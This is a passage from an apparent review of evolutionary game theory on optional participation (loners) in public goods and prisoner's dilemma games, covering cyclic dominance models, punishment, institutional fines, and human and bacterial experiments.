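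The average payoff also stays above the loner's payoff of 0.3. Two cooperators earn 1 each, so the average can exceed 0.3 even when defectors outnumber cooperators. The average is still well below what full cooperation would give.

### Why more temptation means more loners

Increasing b raises only defectors' payoffs, yet the share of defectors falls and the share of loners rises. Szabó and Fáth explain this as a general property of cyclic dominance.

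Suppose that defectors replace cooperators at rate u, cooperators replace loners at rate v, and loners replace defectors at rate w. If x, y and z are the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners in a well-mixed population, then

dx/dt = x(vz − uy)

dy/dt = y(ux − wz)

dz/dt = z(wy − vx).

x, y and z stay constant when they are in the ratio w : v : u. The share of loners is then u/(u + v + w), where u is the rate at which defectors replace cooperators. If all three rates are equal, each strategy has a third of the population. If u then doubles, loners rise to a half, while cooperators and defectors fall to a quarter each.

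A higher b makes defectors better at replacing cooperators. Fewer cooperators are then left to replace loners, so loners become more common and replace more of the defectors. These equations assume fixed rates and random meetings, but lattice simulations show the same response.

### Random networks

Szabó and Hauert also put the prisoner's dilemma on random regular graphs. Each player again has four neighbours, but they can be anywhere in the population. A lattice has many short loops because a player's neighbours have other neighbours in common, while a large random regular graph has hardly any.

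With the same payoffs as on the lattice, loners die out when b is below about 1.039. Above that, the outcome depends on b:

- Up to about 1.485, any oscillations die down and all three strategies settle at steady shares.
- Between about 1.485 and 1.82, the shares oscillate regularly, and the swings get wider as b increases.
- Above about 1.82, the swings grow until one strategy disappears, and the population ends up with a single strategy.

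Cooperators usually disappear first, and loners then replace the defectors. Near the upper threshold, at b = 1.8, about 87 per cent of simulations with a million players ended with only loners and 13 per cent with only defectors.

The difference comes from how local cycles combine. On the lattice, defectors spread in one area while loners spread in another, so the changes cancel out. Random links carry each change quickly across the whole population, which synchronizes the cycles. According to Szabó and Fáth, a lattice behaves much like a random regular graph once about 10 per cent of its links go to random players.

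An approximation that tracks only how often each pair of strategies occurs side by side predicts the random graph's thresholds well, at 1.467 and about 1.85. It makes the same prediction for the lattice, where each player also has four neighbours, but that prediction is wrong because the lattice never oscillates as a whole. The number of neighbours therefore can't explain the oscillations.

Cooperators also do worse on random graphs than on lattices, because they form clusters less easily. The average payoff is lower too, though it remains above the loner's income.

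### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or wait. If one waits, the other does better to shovel, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolutionary snowdrift game with loners*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues set the payoffs at 1 for two cooperators, 0 for two defectors, 1 + c for a defector who meets a cooperator and 1 − c for that cooperator. The value of c is between 0 and 1, and a larger c makes cooperating less rewarding relative to defecting.

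In a well-mixed population without loners, cooperators make up a share 1 − c, and everyone earns 1 − c² per game. Loners disappear if this payoff is above their own payoff σ and take over if it is below. With σ = 0.5, they take over once c exceeds about 0.71. Cooperators, defectors and loners never all coexist.

On a lattice, everyone cooperates or cooperators coexist with defectors when c is small, as they would without loners. When c is larger, loners also survive, and there are more cooperators than there would be without them. A higher σ raises the share of cooperators further.

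### Players who move

On a full lattice, the outcome of the pairwise game depends on whether players can copy neighbours who did not earn more than they did. Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues (2019), in *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma*, kept the Fermi rule but let players copy only neighbours who earned more. At b = 1.4 and σ = 0.5, cooperators died out and the lattice froze with a few isolated defectors among loners, whereas all three strategies coexist under the ordinary rule.

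The freeze happens because a loner's partner also receives σ. A defector surrounded by four loners earns the same as they do, so it has no reason to change. Under the ordinary Fermi rule, though, it would copy a loner half the time. The lattice public goods games of Hauert and colleagues and of Hauert keep all three strategies even though players there copy only better earners, so the problem doesn't affect every game with loners.

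Cardinot and colleagues then left some sites empty and let players who did worse than their neighbours move. Isolated defectors now met one another, earned nothing and turned into loners. This restored the cycle, and the two copying rules gave similar results. When fewer than about 59 per cent of the sites were occupied, cooperators often took over completely. At very low densities, cooperators couldn't form clusters, and loners took over.

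Moving can also harm cooperators. In *Coupled dynamics of mobility and pattern formation in optional public goods* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2012), players leave their site when they have been losing money, and sometimes at random. With r = 2.5 and little random movement, everyone cooperated when 28 per cent of the sites were occupied. With ten times as much random movement, cooperation peaked at 86 per cent. Loners survived up to a larger r when the lattice was fuller or players moved more, because cooperators and defectors then met more often.

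### Several ways of staying out

A population can contain several kinds of loner who behave identically but count as different strategies. *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2014) shows that this is equivalent to having one kind of loner that new players are more likely to become through a random change of strategy. With n kinds, such a change is n times as likely to produce a loner as it would be with one.

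Loners lower the benefit needed for cooperators to be more common than defectors when payoffs have only a weak influence on copying and new strategies are rare. In a large well-mixed population where cooperating gives the partner a benefit at a cost to the cooperator, the benefit must be more than (n + 4)/n times the cost, where n is the number of kinds of loner. This threshold is five times the cost with one kind, three times with two and twice with four. Without loners, no benefit is large enough. For players on a ring who compete to fill the place of a neighbour who has died, the threshold is twice the cost without loners and about 1.57 times with one kind.

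### Hedgers

Strategies other than loners can also complete the cycle. *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2020) adds hedgers, who pay a fee to learn what their partner will do and then copy it. A hedger earns 1 minus the fee with a cooperator or another hedger, loses the fee with a defector, and receives σ with a loner.

On a lattice with σ = 0.3, hedgers completely replaced loners when the fee was 0.05. Defectors then invaded cooperators, cooperators invaded hedgers because cooperators avoided the fee, and hedgers invaded defectors. With a fee of 0.4, hedgers died out and the usual cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners returned. With a fee of 0.22, loners survived when b was low and hedgers survived when b was high. All four strategies coexisted only in a narrow range of b between the two.

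### Exiters

When a loner refuses to play, its partner still receives σ. Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, replace loners with exiters, who take a fixed payoff and leave their partner with nothing, as when someone abandons a joint project for a smaller but safer one.

On a lattice, the result is much the same as with loners. When b is below about 1.04, cooperators and defectors coexist without exiters. Above that, all three strategies usually coexist through the same cycle. If the exit payoff is above about 0.52, exiters take over. In a narrow range just below this value, exiters eliminate the defectors, and the few surviving cooperators then replace the exiters. This range widens when b is above about 1.9, so a very strong temptation to defect can lead to full cooperation. Shen and colleagues conclude that the cycle doesn't depend on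 what the loner's partner receives.

The network matters more. On random regular graphs, the oscillations were sometimes so wide that exiters died out, leaving only defectors. With b = 1.4, this happened when the exit payoff was between 0.30 and 0.35, even though exiting gave a higher payoff than mutual defection.

On scale-free networks, the three strategies coexist without a cycle. Hubs mostly cooperate, while players with few neighbours switch between defecting and exiting. Cooperators were common even at b = 2 for exit payoffs up to about 0.48, and exiters took over only when that payoff exceeded 0.91.

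Abstaining can still matter when it leaves the partner with nothing. *Cooperation in costly-access environments* (Pérez-Martínez, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar game in which everyone who turns up pays a fee, even if the partner stays away. Cooperators pay 1 to give their partner r, and abstainers earn nothing. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and three abstaining ones pays four fees and gains r − 1 from the cooperator. With a fee of 0.1, it does as well as an abstainer when r is 1.4.

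On random regular graphs, everyone abstained below 1.4. Between 1.4 and about 4.2, each simulation ended with a single strategy, which could be any of the three. All three coexisted only above 4.2. Below that, clusters of cooperators couldn't hold out against the defectors at their edges.

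## Which assumptions the loner effect depends on

In the cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners, defectors replace cooperators in every social dilemma, but the other two steps depend on the payoffs. Loners replace defectors only if staying out gives a higher payoff than being in a group of defectors. Cooperators replace loners only if the first few cooperators to meet earn more than the loner's payoff σ. The standard public goods game meets both conditions by construction, but many joint enterprises don't.

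### Payoffs that break the cycle

In the standard game, a defector earns nothing when nobody contributes, while a loner still earns σ. This fits a hunting party that eats its kill in the bush, as Hadza hunters in Tanzania sometimes do with small animals. Anyone who wants a share has to give up a day of gardening to go along, and if nobody in the party makes an effort, a gardener who stayed home does better. In many other societies, hunters carry the meat back to camp, where someone who spent the day gardening can ask for some and so get the meat as well as the gardener's income.

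If defectors also collect σ, a loner among defectors earns the same as they do and has no advantage. When new strategies are rare and players always copy anyone who earned more, a single loner in a population of 100 replaces the defectors only by luck, about once in 100 attempts. The population then defects about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent when defectors do not collect σ.

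The loner effect also requires that loners get no share of the public good. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021) gives examples that meet this condition, such as people who decline to join a business alliance or who quit a secure job instead of working less hard in it. But when warriors defend a village, those who stay at home are safer too. A loner who shares in that safety and still receives σ is a defector with an extra income. Some models of inactive players likewise give absentees a share of the public good.

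The step from loners back to cooperators depends on how well very small groups do. In the standard game, each member of a group of two contributors earns r − 1, the same as in a group of a hundred contributors. But whaling crews, irrigation works and fortifications need many people, and two people who try to build a fort get no benefit from their work.

The same difficulty arises with a non-rival good, which each person can use without leaving less for others. Each contribution then gives every participant a fixed amount, however many there are. Suppose that amount is 0.6, as in the standard game with r = 3 and five participants. Five contributors still earn 2 each, but two contributors earn only 0.2 each. With σ = 1, loners earn more than the members of any group of fewer than four contributors. If the experimenter invites five people at a time, cooperators earn more than loners only once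 they make up about 56 per cent of the population, so a few cooperators cannot spread among loners.

| Joint enterprise | Each of two contributors earns | Loner earns | Defector among defectors earns | Effect on the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool divided among participants | 2 | 1 | 0 | Cycle continues |
| Same, but free riders also collect σ | 2 | 1 | 1 | Loners replace defectors only by luck |
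| Non-rival good, 0.6 per contribution | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | Cooperators can't replace loners |

If returns diminish as groups grow, small groups do best and cooperators replace loners more easily. Opting out therefore explains cooperation better in small, divisible enterprises than in the large collective projects whose origins are hardest to explain.

### Loners who help or harm the public good

Even when the payoffs have the right order, loners may still affect the public good. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto, 2024) gives the example of a bridge between two villages. Someone who crosses by boat doesn't need the bridge, but may still damage it out of spite or help to maintain it.

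In their model each loner adds an amount e to the pool, which the participants divide. If N people receive an invitation and S take part, each participant gains an extra

e(N − S)/S.

When e is negative, loners do damage. Khatun and colleagues vary e and σ from −1 to 1, with N = 5 and r = 3, in an infinite well-mixed population that follows the replicator equation with a very small rate of random switching. Cooperators survive only if σ is positive and e is zero or positive, and generally only if σ is larger than e. They are most common when σ is close to 1 and e is close to 0.

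The payoffs explain why help from loners reduces cooperation. Cooperators and defectors receive the same extra amount, so e doesn't affect which of them earns more. As in the standard game, they earn the same when about 46 per cent of the population are loners. But the extra amount makes free riding more attractive compared with staying out, so participation pays as well as σ with fewer cooperators. At the mixed equilibrium, the cooperators' share of the participants is

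(σ − 0.86e)/(r − 1).

With σ = 0.5, cooperators make up about 13 per cent of the population when e = 0 and 9 per cent when e = 0.2. They disappear once e exceeds about 1.17σ, because defectors and loners then coexist with too few loners for cooperators to spread.

Help from loners also stabilizes the game. When many people stay out, each participant receives a larger bonus, which draws people back in. The population then spirals into the mixed equilibrium instead of cycling endlessly as it does in the standard game.

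Cooperation survives in about a seventh of the range that Khatun and colleagues examine. This understates the effect's robustness, because in half of that range the loner's payoff σ is zero or negative, so nobody gains by leaving a group of defectors. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues defend the importance of voluntary participation in their review *Social Control and the Social Contract* (2010), but they require σ > 0 in their model because the option to abstain is of no interest otherwise.

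The failure when loners do damage is more serious because σ can still be positive in that case, but it depends on the payoff to a volunteer who finds no partner. Khatun and colleagues describe this player as receiving σ, like a loner, but their payoff formula gives σ + 4e, which includes the effect of the other four people. When nearly everyone is a loner, most volunteers are alone. Under this formula, even slight damage then leaves them worse off than loners, so cooperators can't spread.

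If a lone volunteer received only σ, the first cooperators to earn anything different would be those who met in pairs. Each would earn 2 + 1.5e. Khatun and colleagues use σ = 0.5 and e = −0.8 as one of their examples of failure, but here each paired cooperator would earn 0.8, which is more than σ, and cooperators would replace the loners. The same holds for most combinations of positive σ and negative e in their range. The three strategies would again beat one another in a cycle, though the swings would widen over time because damage makes joining less attractive the more people stay out.

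More frequent random switching has a similar but smaller effect in the published model. At a rate of 1 per cent, cooperators also survive when loners do slight damage, for example when σ = 0.8 and e = −0.05, and in some cases where e is larger than σ. Cooperators never survive when σ is negative.

### Cooperation without the benefit of small groups

Another objection is that the loner effect avoids the social dilemma instead of solving it. In the standard game, cooperators recover when groups shrink below r members, and in a group that small a player gets back more from its own contribution than it put in.

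Sigmund and colleagues use an "others-only" game, in which the experimenter multiplies each contribution by r and divides it among the other participants. A contributor gets none of it back, so defecting saves the full contribution in a group of any size.

In an infinite population, this change removes the mixed equilibrium. Every path ends with all players as loners after at most one burst of cooperation, as in the standard game when r is 2 or less. In a finite population where new strategies are rare and players always copy anyone who earned more, the population spends the same share of its time in each strategy as in the standard game, because two cooperators among loners still earn r − 1 each.

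Cooperation doesn't require groups in which contributing is in a player's own interest, but it does require chance events that bring cooperators back when everyone is a loner, and a public good that two people can produce. The others-only game still assumes that two people can produce the good, so it doesn't solve the problem of economies of scale.

### Punishers

Without punishment, loners at best produce a cycle in which cooperation keeps collapsing. Much of the interest in them comes from the further claim that they allow punishment to evolve, and that punishment then makes cooperation last. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes the option to abstain as one possible explanation for the emergence of peer punishment, in which players pay to fine others after the game.

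Peer punishment is hard to explain because a single punisher in a population of defectors contributes, gets little or nothing back, and then pays to fine everyone else in the group. Defecting is no longer profitable once punishers are common, but they have no way of becoming common. Cooperators who contribute without punishing add to the difficulty because they are "second-order" free riders, who benefit from the fines without paying for them.

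Loners solve the first of these problems. Sigmund and colleagues consider cooperators, defectors, loners and peer punishers. Peer punishers contribute and then pay γ to impose a fine β on each defector in their group. A few punishers among loners have no defectors to fine, so they earn as much as cooperators would and replace the loners just as easily.

Defectors soon follow when a cycle passes from loners to cooperators, but when it passes from loners to punishers, a defector faces fines from up to N − 1 people. With a fine of β = 0.2 from each punisher, a contribution of 1 and groups of eight, a defector among seven punishers saves 1 by not contributing and loses 1.4 in fines. Cooperators can still increase among punishers, because the two earn the same when there is nobody to punish, but they take over only by chance.

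With 100 players, rare new strategies and strong imitation, the population consists of punishers almost 95 per cent of the time. If participation is compulsory, it always consists of defectors. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues found the same contrast in 2007 with a gentler copying rule. In their example with r = 3 and σ = 1, punishers prevailed 72 per cent of the time, cooperators 14 per cent, loners 9 per cent and defectors 5 per cent.

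This result depends on chance. In an infinite population, punishers earn less than cooperators as long as any defectors remain. The population ends up as either all loners or a mixture of punishers and cooperators. In the example with groups of eight, punishers must make up more than about 71 per cent of that mixture for it to resist defectors.

Fining second-order free riders, the cooperators who don't punish, makes almost no difference. A punisher can recognise one only if there is a defector in the group, and when new strategies are rare, punishers, non-punishing cooperators and defectors are seldom present together.

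### Paying for punishment in advance

Sigmund and colleagues also study pool punishment, in which punishers pay a fee into a fund before the game. They owe the fee whether or not anyone defects, so they earn less than cooperators even when no one does. Without second-order fines, the population consists of pool punishers a seventh of the time and of each of the other strategies two sevenths of the time.

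Second-order fines reverse this outcome. People who haven't paid into the fund are as visible as people who haven't contributed to the public good, so the fund can fine them even if there are no defectors. Once pool punishers take over, no other strategy can replace them, and in the limit of rare new strategies and strong imitation they prevail all the time. In a population with both kinds of punisher, peer punishers win unless there are second-order fines, in which case pool punishers win.

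Both results require voluntary participation, because defectors win when participation is compulsory, with or without second-order fines. Punishers must also earn more than loners after paying their fee, so r − 1 minus the fee must exceed σ. Finally, imitation must depend strongly on payoffs, because defectors can dominate even the voluntary game when fines are weak and imitation is noisy.

### Who can punish whom

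In these models only contributors punish, and they don't punish loners. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues tested a version in which punishers also fine loners. Punishers became harder to displace once established but much less likely to replace loners in the first place, and the share of time they prevailed fell from 72 to 40 per cent.

Dropping the first restriction changes the result more. In laboratory experiments, some people who don't contribute pay to punish those who do, a behaviour known as antisocial punishment. When a model of the optional game includes it, evolution favours the punishment of cooperators, and punishment no longer promotes cooperation.

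The loner effect depends on whether loners can be fined, as a small extension of Sigmund and colleagues' calculation shows. The extension adds a fifth strategy, a defector who pays to fine contributors. Groups have five members, σ = 1, each fine is 1 and imposing it costs 0.2. If these antisocial punishers can't fine loners, they are as vulnerable to them as ordinary defectors are. They earn nothing from one another, so a loner, who earns 1, replaces them, and the cycle soon reaches the contributors who punish. In a population of 100, those contributors still prevail about 95 per cent of the time.

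If antisocial punishers also fine loners, a single loner among them receives 1 and pays up to 4 in fines, so loners can no longer replace them. Ordinary defectors can, but only by chance, since they earn the same as the antisocial punishers. The population then consists of punishing contributors about 49 per cent of the time and punishing defectors another 49 per cent.

Loners therefore rescue cooperation only if other players cannot reach them. This may well be true of someone who leaves a partnership and moves away, but perhaps not of a villager who refuses to join a communal project and still lives next door.

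### Fines from an institution

When an institution imposes fines, punishment doesn't depend on individual players choosing to punish. But fines large enough to protect a cooperative society may be too small to convert a society of free riders, and fines large enough to convert it may be too expensive. Sasaki and colleagues (2012) call this problem a social trap in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*.

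The trap appears whenever an institution has a fixed amount of punishment for each group. Suppose five people play the others-only game, contributing costs 1, and the defectors in each group split a total fine of 1.2. A lone defector is fined the full 1.2 and would have done better to contribute. Five defectors are fined only 0.24 each, so none of them would gain by contributing. To make contributing worthwhile in a group of defectors, the total fine would have to exceed 5.

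If players can refuse to take part, fines just large enough to maintain cooperation are also enough to establish it. Defectors who pay fines and receive nothing do worse than loners, so loners replace them. Cooperators then replace the loners, and the fines keep defectors from returning. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, classifies the possible cases and finds that whenever fines make both cooperation and defection stable in the compulsory game, they lead to cooperation in the voluntary one.

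Voluntary participation helps cooperation much less when institutions use rewards. If an institution divides a fixed reward among the cooperators in each group, a lone cooperator receives all of it, while each member of a group full of cooperators receives little. Cooperators can therefore spread among defectors without help from loners, but they can't eliminate the defectors.

### Reputation and competing groups

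Loners in the models so far know nothing about the people they might join. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) simulates players who judge the reputations of a group's members before deciding whether to join. Even when players had this information, cooperation did not last if anyone could join. It lasted when a candidate needed the consent of every member, which let members keep defectors out.

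Voluntary participation can also interfere with another mechanism. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* adds loners to a model in which punishment evolves through competition between groups. Voluntary participation raised cooperation in groups of 80, 100 and 120, but only if the loner's payoff was between 0.8 and 1.0, and 0.95 worked best. These results are averages over the last 1,000 of 2,000 periods in 100 simulations. In small groups, where competition between groups already sustained cooperation, voluntary participation reduced it.

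### Punishment when loners affect the pool

The models with punishment also assume that loners have no effect on the public good. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, drop that assumption in a game with cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and loners. Each loner receives a payoff and changes the public good by a separate amount, and either can be positive, negative or zero. The participants split the total change, so each gains or loses e(N − S)/S, as in the model of Khatun and colleagues.

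This term is the same for every participant, so it can't tip the balance between punishers and defectors directly. It matters when punishers first appear among loners. Two punishers who meet have nobody to fine and earn r − 1 + e(N − 2)/2 each. To replace the loners they must earn more than σ, which requires

r > 1 + σ − e(N − 2)/2.

With groups of five and σ = 1, r must exceed 2 if loners have no effect. If each loner adds 0.4 to the pool, an r of 1.4 is enough, and if each takes 0.4 away, r must exceed 2.6. Where loners do harm, punishers can still gain a foothold if σ, the payoff for staying out, is low enough.

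Help from loners has a limit because defectors receive it too. Two defectors who meet among loners earn e(N − 2)/2 each without contributing anything. In groups of five with σ = 1, this exceeds the loner's payoff when e is above about 0.67. Defectors can then invade the loners, and punishers have to compete with them from the start. Once punishers have taken over, hardly any loners are left to help or harm the pool, so e affects how often punishment becomes established much more than how long it lasts.

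## Experiments on voluntary participation

Loners in the models refuse every game, but people in laboratory experiments decide each time whether to play. In some experiments, they must accept or refuse before learning anything about their partners, as loners do. In others, they can leave after seeing how a partner behaved, and many do so to punish the partner.

### Refusing a prisoner's dilemma

In *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) studied what happens when people can refuse to enter particular prisoner's dilemmas. When people could refuse, they earned more overall, and those who intended to cooperate did better relative to those who intended to defect. Participants showed no ability to recognise and avoid defectors. Cooperators gained because they were more willing than defectors to enter a game.

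Suppose a population is half cooperators and half defectors. Two cooperators earn 5 each and two defectors lose 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator loses 6. If everyone has to play, cooperators average −0.5 per meeting and defectors 3. Now suppose cooperators accept every game, defectors accept only three in ten, and both players earn nothing if either refuses. Cooperators then average 1.6 and defectors 1.0, because defectors play less often, although a defector still beats a cooperator whenever the two play.

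The population's average earnings rise only from 1.25 to 1.30, because refusals prevent some profitable games as well as mutual defections. If cooperators turned down even one game in ten, the average would fall to 1.06. So with these payoffs, the option to refuse raises total earnings only if cooperators hardly ever refuse.

Orbell and Dawes proposed in a 1991 model that cooperators are keener to play because people tend to expect others to behave as they do, a bias known as false consensus. Someone who intends to cooperate therefore expects more cooperation than a defector does, and finds the game more attractive.

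Orbell and Dawes found a benefit from voluntary participation in pairs because people who intended to cooperate were more willing to play. This mechanism differs from the loner effect, which doesn't work in pairs drawn at random. In the loner models, cooperators and defectors both accept every game, so refusals can't separate them.

Other experiments from this line of work also suggest that people don't sort themselves by spotting defectors. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports that people choosing partners rejected intending cooperators more often than intending defectors. The earlier *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* tested the prediction that, if everyone cared only about money, cooperators would leave a group when given the option. Cooperators did not leave more often than defectors.

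### The cycle among students

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) directly tested the cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*. Semmann's doctoral dissertation, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), contains the full account.

The players were 280 first-semester biology students in Bonn, Hamburg and Kiel, in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds a computer picked six members of a group at random. Each of the six either took a sure €1.25 or joined a public goods game. Those who joined then chose whether to put €1.25 into a pool, without knowing how many others had joined. The computer multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it equally among everyone who had joined. Anyone who joined alone received €1.25, the same as those who stayed out. The players were anonymous, and a large screen showed the six decisions and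 their payoffs after each round.

These rules match the standard model with N = 6, r = 3.6 and a loner's payoff σ equal to one contribution. A contribution therefore earns the contributor more than it costs only in groups of three or fewer participants.

For the first seven rounds, the experimenters showed players false decisions on the screen. These were mostly loners in six groups (79 per cent of decisions on average), mostly cooperators in eight groups (61 per cent) and mostly defectors in six groups (64 per cent). The players' real choices in round eight followed the cycle from all three starting points. Most players cooperated after seeing mostly loners, defected after seeing mostly cooperators, and stayed out after seeing mostly defectors. By setting the starting points themselves, the experimenters showed that what players saw caused their choices, although the test rests on only 120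 decisions, six per group.

The screen showed real decisions for the remaining 50 rounds. Semmann and colleagues found that when the most common strategy in a group changed between rounds, the new one was the next in the cycle significantly more often than not. They also aligned the groups' data at the round in which each group had its highest share of loners. On average, cooperators rose next, then defectors, then loners again, all within ten rounds. Aligning the data at a peak guarantees that loners decline afterwards, so the evidence for a cycle is the order in which the other strategies rise.

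The long-run shares and payoffs came close to the theory, but not all the way:

| | Model | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Players staying out | 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among those who joined | 38% | 43% |
| Average payoff of a defector | €1.25 | €1.46 |
| Average payoff of a cooperator | €1.25 | €1.32 |

The cooperators' payoff didn't differ significantly from the loners' €1.25, but the other three differences were significant. Defectors earned 14 cents more than cooperators, which matches the formula for the defector's advantage, F(z), when a third of the players stay out. The small-group effect therefore seems to have been about as strong as predicted.

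The number of loners is harder to explain. Fewer students stayed out than expected, and Semmann suggests that they were less averse to risk. But players in the model respond only to average payoffs, and joining paid about €1.40 on average. If the students had behaved like those players, even fewer would have taken the sure €1.25.

In the experiment by Semmann and colleagues, players in all 20 groups could refuse to play, so there was no compulsory game for comparison. The researchers instead compared the level of cooperation, about 30 per cent of all decisions in the last 30 rounds, with that in earlier public goods experiments, where contributions usually drop to almost nothing.

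### Leaving a known partner

The students in that experiment met a new random group each time and couldn't tell who had defected. In Hauk (1999), *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*, players could follow each partner's behaviour. Seven students at a time played prisoner's dilemmas against each of the six others simultaneously, choosing separately for each opponent. Each session had ten matches of ten periods. Before each period a player could decline to play a given opponent, in which case both earned zero.

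The payoffs were those of the example above, with one variation. When both players defected, each lost 1 point in a compulsory game and in a first voluntary game, but gained 1 point in a second voluntary game. Players who refused to play got 0 points in both voluntary games, which was a loner's payoff only in the first, because in the second it was worse than mutual defection.

Perfectly rational, selfish players would never play the first voluntary game, and a well-mixed population of loners, cooperators and defectors also ends up not playing. But Hauk found that complete inactivity was extremely rare. Players soon learned to cooperate and to exclude defectors, and they cooperated more than in the compulsory game.

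In the second voluntary game, players earned less by refusing to play than by defecting against each other. Some refused anyway, to punish a partner who had defected or to signal in the first period that they wanted to cooperate. Hauk concludes that the option to refuse helped cooperation here too. However, there was no compulsory game with the same payoffs, and players cooperated much less than in the compulsory game where mutual defection meant a loss. Hauk attributes this difference to loss aversion, arguing that people risked cooperating to escape a loss but settled for mutual defection when it brought a small gain.

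Hauk also tested whether people have fixed strategies, as most models of partner choice assume. If they do, they should treat two opponents with identical histories in the same way. Of 70 students, 68 treated such opponents differently at least once, though 21 students showed no clear sign of doing so in the last three matches. Most would cooperate with one stranger and defect against another, then extend cooperation to others once one partnership had worked.

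### Entry and exit

In repeated games like these, a player who declines the next round is both refusing a future game and reacting to a past one. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, separated these two effects with a public goods game that pairs of strangers played once.

Each player had 20 tokens. A token kept was worth 3 points to its owner, and a token contributed was worth 2 points to each of the two players. Both earned 60 points if neither contributed and 80 if both contributed everything. In the entry versions, players chose before the game whether to play or take a fixed payoff. In the exit version, they could withdraw after seeing each other's contributions. If either player refused to play or withdrew, both received the fixed payoff.

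| Version | Fixed payoff | Players | Average contribution | Contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | none | 68 | 22% | 43% |
| Entry | 61 | 92 | 22% | 50% |
| Entry, higher payoff | 70 | 154 | 22% | 53% |
| Exit | 61 | 68 | 47% | 25% |

The contribution data from the entry versions include only pairs in which both players chose to play, leaving 68 players at the lower payoff and 38 at the higher one.

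The entry versions put players in the loner's position. The results fit the loner model, in which refusal does not increase cooperation in pairs, but not Orbell and Dawes's account. Nosenzo and Tufano first classified everyone as a cooperator or a free rider in a separate prisoner's dilemma. They found the false consensus bias, as cooperators thought that 48 per cent of the others were cooperators, while free riders thought 31 per cent. But neither a player's type nor their optimism significantly affected the decision to enter; only their attitude to risk did. Raising the fixed payoff from 61 to 70 points cut the share who entered from 86 to 50 per cent, but did not increase the proportion of cooperators among them. Nosenzo and Tufano leave open why Orbell and Dawes found otherwise, and point to the many differences between the two designs.

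The option to withdraw worked as a threat. Players who had contributed more than their partner withdrew in 80 per cent of cases, while those who had contributed the same or less stayed in 90 per cent. Expecting this, players contributed more than twice as much as in the compulsory game. But much of the extra contribution brought no return, because at least one player withdrew in 76 per cent of pairs. Both then received 61 points, one more than they would have earned if neither had contributed.

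Loners in the models cannot make such a threat, because they choose before they know anything. The longer experiments that Nosenzo and Tufano review also suggest that leaving matters more than declining to enter. In a 2014 study by Wilson and Wu, cooperation rose substantially when either player could end a repeated prisoner's dilemma for good. My and Chalvignac (2010) ran a repeated public goods game with and without an opt-out before each round. This design is close to the loner model and includes the control that Semmann and colleagues lacked. The opt-out had a weak positive effect.

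People may also act out of spite toward those who stay out. In experiments by Cason and colleagues, which Nosenzo and Tufano also review, players who declined to take part still benefited from the public good. Some participants contributed less than was best for themselves in order to hurt these players. The models do not include this spite, because their loners affect others only through payoffs.

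### Choosing where to contribute

"Participation" sometimes means choosing how to divide contributions among several games. In *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, Shi, Romić and colleagues (2020) put 596 students in Kunming on three kinds of network for 50 rounds. Each player belonged to several overlapping public goods games, as in the lattice models, and could contribute either five units or nothing each round. Every pool multiplied contributions by four. In one condition the computer divided a player's units evenly among the games, and in the other the player decided how to divide them.

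About half the players contributed in the first condition and more than 80 per cent in the second, on every network and from the first round. Players who could direct their units also ended up richer, and they gave more to the pools that had paid well in the previous round.

Players who "did not participate" in this experiment still collected their share of the pools and received no fixed income for staying out, so they were defectors rather than loners. The experiment doesn't test the loner model, although its title and vocabulary might suggest that it does. It does show how strongly people respond to past play. With the even split, the chance that a player contributed was between 30 and 40 per cent when no neighbour had contributed in the previous round, and around 60 per cent when all four had.

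### Bacteria in the loner's role

Bacteria come closer to the models in one respect, because they inherit their strategies and can't change them between rounds. When iron is scarce, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases pyoverdine, a molecule that binds iron so that cells can take it up. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can use pyoverdine, including cells that don't make it.

Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016), in *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity*, mixed three strains. The cooperator was a standard laboratory strain that makes pyoverdine, and the defector was the same strain without the genes for making it. The loner, one of six natural isolates they tried, makes a different pyoverdine with its own receptor and does not use the cooperator's.

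The payoffs have the order that the loner effect requires, with cooperators among themselves gaining the most, then loners, then defectors among themselves. If the benefit of the cooperator's pyoverdine is 1, making it subtracts about 0.20, so cooperators among themselves gain 0.80. The loner's molecule is only 74 per cent as effective, which leaves a loner about 0.54 if making it subtracts the same amount, as Inglis and colleagues assume. Defectors among themselves gain nothing, and they hardly grew on their own.

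In iron-poor liquid, the three strains beat one another in a cycle. Over 24 hours, the ratio of cooperators to loners grew by a factor of 1.6, that of loners to defectors by 1.24, and that of defectors to cooperators by 2.6. With plenty of iron, when no strain needs pyoverdine, the loner strain outgrew both others and the cycle disappeared, which shows that the cycle came from the shared pyoverdine.

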